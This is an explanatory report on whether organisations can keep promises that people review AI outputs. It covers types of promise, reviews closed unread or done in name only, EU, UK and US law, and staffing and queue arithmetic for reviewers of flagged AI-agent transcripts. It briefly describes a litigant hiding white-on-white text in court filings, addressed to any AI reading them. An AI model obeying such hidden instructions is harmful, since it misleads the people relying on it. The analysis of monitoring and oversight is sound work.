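# Promises of human review of AI outputs: whether they can be kept and how to check

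## What promises of human review say and how they fail

Human review of AI outputs means a person examines what an AI system has produced or done, and has the power to change or stop it. Companies and public bodies promise this review as a safeguard against the system's mistakes. The promises cover decisions on loans and medical treatment, posts that software has marked as harmful, appeals against those decisions, and the logs of AI agents, which carry out computer tasks with little supervision. Some promises are made to meet a legal duty, and others are voluntary.

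A hypothetical lender uses an AI system to screen loan applications and tells its customers that a person reviews every rejection. The system rejects 1,200 applications a day. The lender has four reviewers who each spend six hours a day on rejections, which leaves 72 seconds per rejection. If a file takes twelve minutes to examine properly, the team's review capacity (the number of items it can properly examine in a given time) is 120 files a day. Coverage, the share of items that are properly reviewed, is then 10 percent at best. The lender must either send out most rejections unread or have reviewers sign off on all of them after a brief look.

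### Five kinds of promise

How badly the lender has failed depends on what exactly it promised. Most promises of human review fit one of five types.

| Commitment | Typical wording (composed for illustration) | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every output before it takes effect | "Nothing goes out until a member of staff has approved it." | An output takes effect without approval, or the approver had no real chance to judge it |
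| A person reviews every flagged item | "Our team reviews all reported content." | A report lapses, or software closes it, before anyone looks |
| A person decides every appeal | "If you appeal, a person will look at your case again." | Software rejects or closes an appeal |
| A person checks a sample afterwards | "We regularly audit a selection of decisions." | The organisation checks fewer items than it stated |
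| A person is able to intervene | "Staff can override the system at any time." | Nobody is watching, or staff cannot in practice use the override |

Promises of human review are often narrower than they sound. US health insurers have made one about prior authorization, the consent an insurer must give before it pays for certain treatments. According to AHIP and BCBSA's *Prior Authorization Industry Initiative* (2026), a presentation by two insurers' associations to state regulators, every denial on grounds of medical necessity "will be reviewed by a licensed and qualified clinician". The pledge doesn't cover approvals, so software may grant them alone. It also sets no minimum time per case and no number of clinicians, so a clinician who signed a denial after ten seconds would arguably comply. The same insurers have promised to give at least 80 percent of approvals in real time by 2027. *Voluntary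 Industry Prior Authorization Commitments*, a critique by the National Health Law Program, an advocacy group, warns that efforts to speed up decisions often rely on overworked clinicians or on algorithmic tools that cut corners.

Public bodies' promises of review can be just as loose. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) requires review before an AI output leads to a decision or leaves the agency, and the reviewer must be willing to take the blame if the output is wrong. This is a demanding standard, but the same two pages accept a sample as sufficient for repetitive batch work, treat closing a ticket as adequate control in many cases, and ask for a review log only where an agency considers one appropriate. An Oregon agency could therefore truthfully say that a person had reviewed an output, yet have nothing that would let an outsider check the claim.

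Promises about flags also need close reading. A flag is a mark, usually set by software but sometimes by a user, that an item may need attention. YouTube tells users that its reviewers "carefully review flagged content 24 hours a day, 7 days a week", and that it acts on videos flagged by users only after human review. The second statement covers only removals, so it would remain true even if nobody ever read a user's flag. For flags set by its own systems, YouTube says that software may decide alone when it is highly confident of a violation, and that in the majority of cases a trained reviewer evaluates the content before any action. Removing obvious spam automatically therefore breaks no promise. YouTube makes a much firmer commitment on appeals, saying that "a human will review the appeal". Google's *Transparency Report* adds that this person is a senior reviewer who did not make the original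 decision, and an auditor can test both claims.

An organisation that says it checks only a sample can still fail to check the whole sample. YouTube estimates how many views go to rule-breaking videos by having people rate a sample of videos. For about four weeks in early 2020, it had too few raters to finish the sample. It disclosed the shortfall and warned that the figures for part of that period might not be representative.

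The promise that staff can intervene is the easiest to make and the hardest to test, because staff may have the authority for years without using it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to override it, but *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes several obstacles: excessive workloads, inadequate training, no clear guidance on when to override, and in some offices managers who discouraged or forbade overrides.

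### In the loop and on the loop

Organisations often describe human review as "human in the loop" or "human on the loop", and use both phrases loosely. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose a causal test that asks what happens if the person does nothing. A human is in the loop if the system cannot produce its decision without their contribution, and on the loop if the system carries on by default but they can redirect it. One machine can involve both. In their example, a car waits for the driver to confirm each lane change (in the loop) but picks its own route unless the driver objects (on the loop). It also brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could intervene.

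The timing of a review also limits what it can change. Someone watching a live system can stop a decision, but someone reading last week's logs can only change how the system behaves in future, at least as Baum and Laux define the role. Checking a sample of past decisions therefore does little for an applicant whose loan the lender has already refused.

The distinction also affects how a shortage of reviewers shows up. With a gate, a backlog of items due for review builds up, and managers come under pressure to approve them with little scrutiny. With a switch, there is no backlog because outputs keep flowing even when nobody is watching, and a month without interventions could mean either that the system made no errors or that nobody noticed them.

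Some organisations openly stop requiring a person to approve each action beforehand. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, used to ask most users for permission before it ran commands. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let about 20 percent of sessions run with full automatic approval, and that people grant the agent more freedom as they gain experience. In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check the default on most of its subscription plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The agent goes back to asking for manual approval if the check blocks it three times in a row or twenty times in a session. Anthropic withdrew a form of human review, rather than promising it and failing to provide it.

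### From output to remedy

An AI output goes through several steps before it can be corrected. It is flagged and enters a queue, a reviewer opens it, judges it and decides what to do, and someone carries out the decision. On YouTube, the output under review may be the software's own judgement that a video breaks the rules, and the remedy may be restoring the video. With AI agents, the item is usually a transcript, the full record of one session including the agent's actions. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how frontier AI companies handle these transcripts. An AI monitor, a model that reads another system's activity, flags what looks suspicious. After the agent has already acted, human reviewers judge the flagged activity and choose a response.

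Review can fail at any of these steps, including the last. Hopkins's *If your AI risk register says ‘human review’, send it back* describes a Florida case in which a lawyer told the court that he had found invented authorities in an AI-written draft, removed them and prepared a corrected version, but the uncorrected draft reached the court. In another case, a litigant hid white-on-white text in his filings, addressed to any AI system that might read them. The trick failed because the court was not using one, but a person checking an AI summary of the filings would not have seen the hidden text.

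Items are most easily lost in the queue for review. *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, a ruling by the Oversight Board, which hears disputes over content decisions at Instagram's owner, Meta, describes a reportedly AI-generated sexualised video of a woman that an Instagram user posted in September 2025. Meta's software identified the post the next day. Two users then reported it, and one of them appealed. Meta did not prioritise the post for human review at any of these points. Its specialists looked at the video only after the Board raised the case, and they decided to leave it up for adults. The Board overruled them. The case shows that an item can miss several chances for human review, and that reviewers may decide wrongly when they do see it. It does not show a broken promise to review every report, because Meta had not made one.

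### Closed without review, or reviewed in name only

Promises of human review fail in two main ways, and it is worth keeping them apart because the evidence for each is different.

An item due for human review is closed without review when someone or something resolves it, drops it or lets it expire before a person looks at it. The Independent reported that in an earlier Meta case, the company did not review a user's report of a pornographic AI fake of an Indian public figure within 48 hours, so the system closed the ticket and took no action. Engadget's *Meta’s Oversight Board raises concerns over automated moderation of hate speech* traces automatic closing to early 2020, when Meta introduced it to free its reviewers for high-risk reports.

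The other failure is nominal review, in which the record names a person as the reviewer but that person had no real chance to judge the item. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) calls this "fictional human oversight", meaning supervision on paper in which "the reviewer lacks the practical capacity to exercise independent judgment". The reviewer may lack time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentive. The paper is a perspective piece and does not estimate how common the problem is. The term fits the lender whose staff sign a file every 72 seconds. It fits the expired Meta ticket less well, because that ticket had no reviewer.

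Anthropic's figures on permission prompts suggest how human review can become a formality. Users approved 97 percent of the prompts. The company concedes that most of the commands were probably harmless, so the rate alone proves little. But when the agent presented a whole plan for approval, users rejected 39 percent, which suggests that they could scrutinize its work but had stopped doing so for the smaller prompts. Anthropic then had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions and replaced one prompt in each with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers blocked it. They were not working on their own projects and may have cared less than usual, and Anthropic was arguing for its own automated replacement for the prompts. Even with a generous allowance for both, a click on "approve" is weak evidence that the user has assessed the command.

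The two failures leave different traces. When an item is closed without review, its record lacks a reviewer's name and the time anyone opened it, and the closing time often falls exactly on a deadline. Nominal review leaves a complete record, so it can be detected only by looking at how people worked, never by counting finished reviews. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest measuring review time, the override rate (the share of reviewed items on which the person changes the machine's result) and the catch rate on planted errors (the share of known mistakes, secretly added to the queue, that reviewers notice). *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends much the same set, along with the age of the queue and dwell time, which is how long a reviewer has an item open before deciding. None of these measures is conclusive alone, since a low override rate, for example, may mean that reviewers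 aren't paying attention or that the system is good.

A promise of human review can fail in both ways at once. Suppose the invented lender sets a target, and its four reviewers sign off 600 rejections a day, spending under two and a half minutes on each, a fifth of the time a file needs. Software closes the other 600 when their deadline passes. Half the files get no review and the other half get a nominal one, but the manager's dashboard shows 600 completed reviews and no backlog. Failures are harder to identify in real cases. The Engadget article describes six user reports about one Instagram post. Meta's systems cleared or closed four of them, and human reviewers found no violation in the other two. The outcome doesn't show whether those two reviewers had a fair chance to judge, since careful reviewers also make mistakes.

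### Why volume matters

Both failures become more likely as the number of items grows, and AI makes items quick to make. Tate and Yang, in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, describe workplaces where someone uses generative AI to produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes and an expert then spends hours checking and rewriting it. The writer used to do about 80 percent of the work and the reviewer the rest; Tate and Yang estimate that the split is now roughly reversed. Some reviewers told them they sometimes just "let it go".

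In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) describes the load on reviewers as the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs. When that load exceeds the time available, some items go unreviewed or each gets a thinner review. There is some evidence of thinner review at patent offices. When examiners get fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are on average less valid. The number of applications can also jump. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

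Naito's main argument is that AI output can grow faster than the capacity to review it. Output can compound, whereas capacity tends to rise by a steady amount each year because an organisation has to recruit and train reviewers. If the load grows by 30 percent a year, doubling the number of reviewers offsets 2.6 years of growth. The calculation uses assumed rates, and Naito limits it to places where anyone may submit material, such as courts and patent offices. A hospital whose doctors check AI readings of their own patients' scans controls its caseload and may well keep up. The argument is also weaker if review capacity can compound, for instance because reviewers get better tools every year. The load then overtakes them only if it grows faster than their speed does, and the extra speed helps only if they still read what they sign.

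## What the law requires of a human reviewer

The lender in the earlier example chose to promise that a person reviews every rejection. Even without that promise, data protection law in the European Union and the United Kingdom would give it reasons to involve a person, and the EU's rules on AI will add further duties from December 2027. Under these laws, the reviewer needs competence, the authority to change the result and often training. The laws leave the number of reviewers and the time each spends on a case almost entirely to the organisation.

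### Decisions without meaningful human involvement

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way, such as an automatic refusal of credit. The right does not apply if the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

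The lender can therefore comply with the law in two ways. It can involve a person in every decision, so that Article 22 does not apply, or it can automate its decisions under one of the exceptions and provide a reviewer to applicants who ask for one. The second option needs far fewer reviewers, because only some applicants will ask, but it would break the lender's promise to review every rejection.

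Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities published in 2018, a decision can count as solely automated even when an employee has signed it. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of how law treats people who work alongside algorithms, quotes the test. Oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies machine-made profiles without influencing the result does not count. A Dutch appeal court reasoned similarly in 2023 in cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. However, the guidelines do not bind courts, and *Humans in the Loop* notes that some scholars read "solely" literally, so that even a nominal human would take the decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

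The guidelines set no minimum time for a review, but time still matters under them because a reviewer who has 72 seconds for a file that takes twelve minutes cannot consider all the relevant data. The lender's staffing would be evidence against it, although no rule sets how many people it should employ.

Automated decisions are also often made in several steps. Crootof and her co-authors cite the legal scholars Reuben Binns and Michael Veale, who pointed out that Article 22 seems to cover only the last one. If software produces a score and a bank employee then refuses the loan, the last step is human, even if the score determined the outcome. The Court of Justice of the EU closed part of this gap in December 2023, in its SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts, argued that the bank made the decision and that the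 agency only supplied information. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

After SCHUFA, an employee's signature does not stop a score from counting as an automated decision if the bank follows the score in practice. But the court set no threshold for how heavily the bank must rely on it. How often the bank's staff override the score would be useful evidence, though not conclusive on its own.

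Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers may issue regulations on what counts as meaningful. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions, provided that they tell people about them and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. For most significant decisions, the test therefore determines whether these safeguards apply, and no longer whether the organisation may automate the decision.

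### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes its oversight duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. One group is stand-alone systems for certain uses, including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to a summary in the National Law Review. The lender's system would probably belong to this group. The other group is AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

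Article 14 deals with the design of the product. The official text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 14*, requires the provider to supply a system that lets its overseers understand its capacities and limits, detect anomalies and interpret its output correctly. It must also let them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's result and discount evidence against it. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider could satisfy the article with a good interface and a stop button, even if the deployer then gave the system to one exhausted employee.

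Article 14 also does not generally require a person to approve each output. The exception is for certain biometric identifications, such as a face match. According to Blue Note Logic's *Deployers's obligations*, an unofficial guide, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must confirm the identification before anyone acts on it. The rule does not limit how many matches the same two people may confirm in an hour.

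The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Banks and other financial institutions satisfy the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules of financial services law. The article does not require anyone to record how long a reviewer spent on a case.

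The best argument for a staffing duty rests on the word "support". A regulator could reasonably say that a reviewer with 72 seconds per file lacks the necessary support, however well trained she is. The lender would reply that the article's third paragraph preserves a deployer's "freedom to organise its own resources and activities" in carrying out the oversight measures. I read that paragraph as letting the deployer choose how to carry out oversight, but not as excusing oversight that does not work.

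The EU has postponed these duties, and no court can settle the point until they apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) moves the date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 and sets 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use on the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender that installs its system in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design may therefore never have to give its applicants the oversight that Article 26 describes.

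The 2026 amendments affect Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. For AI in regulated products, the European Commission may limit parts of Article 14 where product safety law already gives equivalent protection. Under the rewritten Article 4, organisations are to support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level of it, although overseers of high-risk systems must still have the training that Article 26 requires. The Commission also has to write guidelines on Articles 14 and 26.

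Technical standards could also add detail, since a provider that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply. Most of these standards are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the rest are still in development. The articles contain no concrete figure for workload, so any such figure would have to come from the guidelines or the standards.

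Even so, the final Act is stronger than the 2021 draft, which Crootof and her co-authors criticised. Under the draft, an organisation using a high-risk system only had to follow the provider's instructions on oversight. It had no duty to train the overseer, give her authority or arrange her hours to limit fatigue. Article 26 now covers training and authority, but leaves fatigue and working hours to the organisation.

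### Appeals on online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to online platforms generally since February 2024, requires all but small companies to let users complain about content moderation decisions, such as the removal of a post. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide these complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means.

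The duty covers every complaint, but it requires supervision, which is a looser term than review. A platform could argue that it complies if software proposes an answer to each complaint while qualified staff monitor the process and read the difficult cases. That argument is harder to make about YouTube's promise that a human will review the appeal, so a platform can comply with the law and still break its own promise.

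The same Act comes closer than the GDPR or the AI Act to regulating staff numbers. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must publish how many people they assign to content moderation, including complaint handling, broken down by official EU language. They must also describe these people's qualifications, training and support, and undergo yearly independent audits. These rules set no minimum number of staff, but they let an outsider roughly compare the number of complaints with the number of staff. The comparison is imprecise because moderators divide their time between complaints and other work.

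### What makes oversight meaningful

None of these laws gives a full account of what makes human involvement meaningful. The EDPS, the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, offers no legal interpretation in its 2025 briefing, but it does describe what works in practice. It calls oversight meaningful if the person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions, as opposed to being a formality. Drawing on research by Sterz and colleagues, it names four conditions for effective oversight:

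- The system gives the person a means to intervene and override it.
- The person has the information needed to understand and evaluate its decisions.
- The person has agency, meaning real freedom to override the system when appropriate.
- The person has fitting intentions, such as wanting decisions to be fair.

The AI Act covers the first two conditions through the design of the system, and the third through the reviewer's authority. Formal authority is not always enough, and some reviewers lack even that. When England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

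The fourth condition is much harder to legislate for. The EDPS describes experiments by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. The researchers did not find that participants followed the fair recommendations more than the unfair ones, and employees tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A reviewer can therefore be competent, trained and authorised, and still let through discrimination that the law is meant to prevent.

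The briefing is clearer than the statutes about reviewers' time. It makes organisations responsible for giving reviewers enough time, which depends on the task. For example, confirming that a picture shows a person driving is quicker than judging whether it shows a traffic offence. The briefing also recommends stable contracts, fair pay, healthy hours, and training that includes examples of the system's failures. External auditors should check whether reviewers have enough time and information to intervene.

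The European Data Protection Supervisor's most demanding advice is that if staff rely heavily on a system that only makes recommendations, the organisation should presume that the decisions are automated and organise its oversight accordingly. The police in Durham, England, used a tool that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say but frequently followed the tool. A police force that took this advice could not cite its officers' final say as proof of human judgement.

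### How a legal test can reward nominal review

A rule that applies only to automated decisions gives organisations a reason to add a person to avoid it. Crootof and her co-authors call this regulatory arbitrage. Under the GDPR, human involvement frees an organisation from the extra duties attached to solely automated decisions, and the cheapest form of involvement is an employee who signs quickly. In principle, the guidelines remove this incentive by treating token involvement as no involvement. But nominal review is hard to detect from the records, so the lender saves money on staff and risks a penalty only if somebody looks closely.

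The United States has a similar incentive in medicine. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, software that supports a health professional's decisions is likely to escape regulation as a medical device, and so avoid a costly approval process, if the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The rule depends on what the developer intends, so it does not require doctors to actually check the recommendations. Duke University's team worked with regulators to make sure that Sepsis Watch, its sepsis alert system, qualified as decision support. That status would not depend on whether Duke's doctors checked the alerts, though this does not suggest that they failed to.

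Liability can have the same effect. If a diagnostic algorithm suggests the wrong diagnosis and a doctor accepts it, the doctor is more likely to be liable than the developer, although the law is still uncertain. Developers therefore have an incentive to leave a person formally in charge, even one with little influence. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Oregon's requirement that a reviewer be willing to take the blame could put the reviewer in this position unless the agency also gives them time and real power.

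A human reviewer can also help a US public body defend itself in court. Teachers in Houston successfully argued that a secret algorithm for evaluating them violated their right to due process. Crootof and her co-authors argue that a person in the loop makes such challenges harder to win, which gives agencies a reason to include one whether or not that person improves the decision.

Defining human review in a statute helps only partly. A 2022 Colorado law requires "meaningful human review" when a state or local agency uses facial recognition to make decisions with legal effects. It defines this as review or oversight by one or more trained people with the authority to alter the decision. The definition excludes a clerk with no power to change the decision, but it does not limit how many decisions one trained person may handle.

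*Humans in the Loop* shows that these incentives exist but does not measure how often organisations act on them. Some rules instead encourage organisations to leave humans out. YouTube reportedly automates copyright removals partly because a human reviewer would raise expectations of a full, expensive analysis of whether the use was fair.

### Should the law set a ratio?

Lawmakers have good reasons not to set a ratio of reviewers to cases in a general law. The time a case needs depends on the decision, as the EDPS's driving example shows, and a ratio that suits face matches would be badly wrong for disability benefits. A fixed ratio would also go out of date as systems and tools improve. The cost would be hardest on small organisations, and lawmakers cited the burden of compliance when they loosened the AI Act in 2026. A minimum review time would be easy to fake, because a reviewer can leave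 a file open while doing something else. Crootof and her co-authors, who want more detailed rules, accept that heavy regulation may be less justified where mistakes do not threaten lives.

Flexible legal requirements leave the argument about staffing until after the harm has occurred. A rejected applicant does not know how many reviewers the lender has or how long they spend on a file. The law also sets standards for the individual reviewer, although the organisation assigns her workload. Crootof and her co-authors warn that a law which demands a human and stops there does little to make the system work well.

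Other areas of law show that much more detail is possible. US rail rules require designers of train control systems to keep the operator involved for at least thirty minutes at a time, so that she keeps track of what the train is doing. They also limit displays to seven colours. The US nuclear regulator's guidelines on control rooms and similar equipment run to 563 pages, and US laboratory rules cap the number of smear slides one person may examine in a day. But these rules cover narrow tasks with a clear purpose, usually preventing accidents or missed disease. The AI Act covers uses as varied as hiring and policing, and it is much harder to measure whether a reviewer has protected someone's fundamental rights.

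A single ratio for all high-risk AI would therefore be a mistake, but that does not justify having no staffing duty. The rail rules offer a better model, under which companies must write down their assumptions about human performance so that they can later compare them with experience. A similar rule for AI would require an organisation to state how long a proper review takes and how many cases it gives each reviewer. The lender would then have to state that a proper review takes twelve minutes and that its reviewers have 72 seconds per case.

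The table compares the main provisions as they stood in December 2026.

| Law | When it applies | What the reviewer must be able to do | Staff numbers or time | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Change the decision, after considering all relevant data (under the guidelines) | None | Applies since 2018 |
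| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (UK) | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Have a meaningful part in the decision; ministers may define this further | None | In force |
| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | Design of high-risk AI systems | Understand, interpret, override and stop the system | Two people for certain biometric identifications; no time per case | Applies from 2 December 2027 (stand-alone systems) or 2 August 2028 (AI in regulated products) |
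| AI Act, Article 26 (EU) | Use of high-risk AI systems | Oversee the system with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | None; the deployer organises its own resources | Same dates as Article 14 |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) (EU) | Users' complaints about moderation decisions | Supervise the decisions as appropriately qualified staff | No minimum; the largest platforms must publish staff numbers | Applies to platforms generally since February 2024 |
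| Facial recognition law (Colorado) | Government decisions with legal effects that use facial recognition | Alter the decision, after training | At least one person; no time per case | Enacted in 2022 |

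## Calculating whether there are enough reviewers

Anyone who knows how many items need review and how long each one takes can use simple arithmetic to check whether an organisation has enough reviewers to keep a promise of human review. The calculation doesn't show whether the reviewers do the work.

Take an invented company whose AI agents run 40,000 sessions a day. An AI monitor flags 1.5 percent of them, and the company has promised that a person reviews every flagged session. The basic formula is:

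Reviewers on shift = items per day × share sent to review × minutes per item ÷ productive minutes per reviewer

The monitor flags 600 sessions a day. Each takes 12 minutes to review, for a total of 120 hours. If a reviewer spends five hours of each shift on reviews, the company needs 24 reviewers on shift. Assuming eight hours of reviewing per shift would give only 15, because it leaves no time for breaks, meetings and paperwork.

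The result depends heavily on the flag rate. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI monitors at Anthropic flag only one to two transcripts per thousand. At that rate, the invented company would need at most four reviewers on shift.

### How long a review takes

Minutes per item is often the hardest input to estimate. Some of the best public evidence for agent transcripts comes from studies in which people labeled them. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), reviewers took about 8 to 12 minutes per transcript to check industrial AI agents' work for fabricated information. Annotators in *Counsel* (2026) needed about 20 minutes per transcript for one set of agent tasks and 30 for another that involved code, even though an AI judge had already marked the suspected errors. For *TRAIL* (2025), annotators spent 30 to 40 minutes on each transcript,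 and four rounds of verification brought the total to about two hours.

With 8 minutes per item, the invented company needs 16 reviewers on shift, and with 30 minutes it needs 60. A company's reviewers may work faster than these annotators, because they only have to decide whether a session is harmful, not label every error in it. But they also have to act on what they find, so an estimate that covers only the reading will be too low. Naito divides the time per item into identifying the kind of statement, judging it, and responding, for example by drafting a reasoned rejection.

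### From one shift to a full team

The World Health Organization recommends a similar calculation for clinics and hospitals in its *Workload Indicators of Staffing Need (WISN) User Manual, 2nd edition*. Managers multiply each task's yearly volume by the time it should take, then divide by the hours a worker is actually available in a year. In *Application of workload indicators to assess the allocation of orthopedists*, a study of a Brazilian hospital, surgeons contracted for two days a week lost about 28 of their 104 days a year to holidays and training.

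The calculation for the invented company needs similar adjustments. The company operates every day of the year, while each reviewer works 210 days after subtracting weekends, holidays, illness and training. It also wants a second opinion on a tenth of the flags and some spare capacity for busy days.

| Step | Assumption | Calculation | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic need on shift | 600 flags at 12 minutes; 300 productive minutes each | 7,200 ÷ 300 | 24 |
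| Second opinions | A second person spends 12 minutes on 10 percent of flags | 24 × 1.1 | 26.4 |
| Spare capacity | Reviews fill 85 percent of productive time | 26.4 ÷ 0.85 | 31 |
| Days covered and absence | 365 days of cover; 210 days worked per person | 31 × 365 ÷ 210 | 54 |

The company therefore has to employ 54 people to keep 31 on shift. If it announced "24 reviewers" and meant its whole staff, only about 14 would be at work on an average day.

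Ten percent is a modest allowance for second opinions. The checks for *TRAIL* took at least twice as long as the original labelling and changed between 5 and 6 percent of the steps they covered. Whether such checking is worth the time depends on how much harm a wrong decision can do.

### What happens with six reviewers

Suppose the company has only six reviewers on shift. They can properly review 150 flags a day, a quarter of what arrives. *AI Space Physics* (2026) defines each day's backlog as the previous day's backlog plus new items minus the number reviewers can handle, or zero if the result is negative. Here the backlog grows by 450 a day and reaches 13,500 after 30 days. If the monitor then stopped flagging anything, the six reviewers would need 90 days to catch up.

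The company could instead order them to clear the queue every day, which would leave three minutes per item. This may not save time, because errors that slip past a reviewer can come back later as complaints or repairs, a process that Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) model in *Queue & AI*. If 5 percent of the company's rushed reviews led to an incident that took the same team two hours to sort out, the 30 incidents a day would take 60 hours, twice the team's daily reviewing time.

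An outsider can check claims about waiting times with Little's law. Under this law, the average number of items in a queue equals the average arrival rate multiplied by the average wait, because each item adds to the length of the queue for exactly as long as it waits. A company that receives 600 flags a day and deals with them in one day on average should have about 600 in its queue. If it has 3,000, the average wait is five days. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) shows that the law is exact over any finite period, however arrivals vary and whatever order people work in.

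A growing backlog can still make the average wait look much too short. If the six reviewers always take the oldest flag first, they complete 4,500 reviews in the first 30 days, with an average wait of about 11 days. Little's law also gives 11 days for this period, because it includes only the waiting that has already happened. But a session flagged on day 30 will wait 90 days. An auditor should ask how long the flags still in the queue have been waiting, as well as the average wait for completed reviews.

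### Why queues form before capacity runs out

A team of exactly 24 reviewers has just enough time for 600 flags, but it will still fall behind because flags don't arrive evenly. Reviewers' idle time when few flags come in can't be saved to clear the queue that builds up when many do.

Bartolucci and Vivo use a standard formula from queueing theory for the average wait before a review begins:

Average wait = utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation) × variability factor × average time per item

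Utilisation is the share of available time that the work takes up. The variability factor is (1 + c²) ÷ 2, where c is the standard deviation of review times divided by their average. The factor equals one half if every item takes the same time, and it is larger if a few items take hours.

If a single specialist handles difficult cases in 12 minutes on average, with a variability factor of 1, the formula gives a wait of 48 minutes per case at 80 percent utilisation. The wait rises to 108 minutes at 90 percent, almost four hours at 95 percent, and about 20 working hours at 99 percent, or four days of five productive hours. At 100 percent the formula gives no finite answer, because the queue never settles at a stable length.

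This affects large teams less. The formula treats a team as one very fast worker, so if 24 reviewers shared a single queue at 95 percent utilisation, a case would wait about ten minutes. But many teams can't share all their work. If only one reviewer reads Finnish, or only two can judge a suspected cyberattack, their queues behave like the specialist's queue. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that the bottleneck is typically a small group of senior or specialist staff, which a company's total headcount doesn't reveal.

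The formula also assumes that items arrive independently of each other, but in a sudden surge they don't. A new model or a change to the monitor could double the number of flags overnight. Suppose the company receives 1,200 flags a day for three days. The 31 reviewers in the table can handle about 700 a day with second opinions, so they would build up a backlog of roughly 1,500 and need two weeks to clear it. A team of 27, which has almost no spare capacity in an ordinary week, would need more than four months to clear its backlog.

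### Rare problems and false alarms

Reviewers may spend most of their time reading harmless sessions. Suppose one session in 10,000 is bad, and the monitor catches every bad session but wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. In 40,000 sessions, it would flag four bad ones and about 400 harmless ones, so 99 percent of the flags would be false. Reviewing all 404 would take 81 hours, or about 20 hours for each bad session found.

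Making the agents safer would barely reduce this load. If the number of bad sessions fell from four to two, the reviewers would still have 402 flags to read. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent would leave only 44 flags, which two reviewers could handle. But a monitor that flags fewer sessions may also miss more bad ones, and reviewers who see only flagged sessions would not see the ones it missed.

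A monitor's published test results can overstate the share of its flags that will be correct in real use. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that this share depends on how common bad cases are, and that test sets contain far more of them than real use does. If the same monitor were tested on a set in which half the sessions were bad, 99 percent of its flags would be correct.

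The benchmark paper instead starts from the number of available reviewers and works out how many false alarms the monitor may raise. With six reviewers, the invented company can review 150 flags a day, so the false-alarm rate can be at most about 0.37 percent. Adjusting the threshold may not bring the rate that low. If the monitor gives its highest possible score to 1 percent of harmless sessions, any threshold that flags anything will flag all of those. The company would then need a better monitor, more reviewers or a narrower promise.

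### Where to find the numbers

Outsiders rarely find every input in one place.

| Input | Where to look | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Items per day | Transparency reports, regulatory filings | Reports, decisions and pieces of content are different units |
| Share sent to review | Transparency and safety reports | A flag may go to another AI system before any person sees it |
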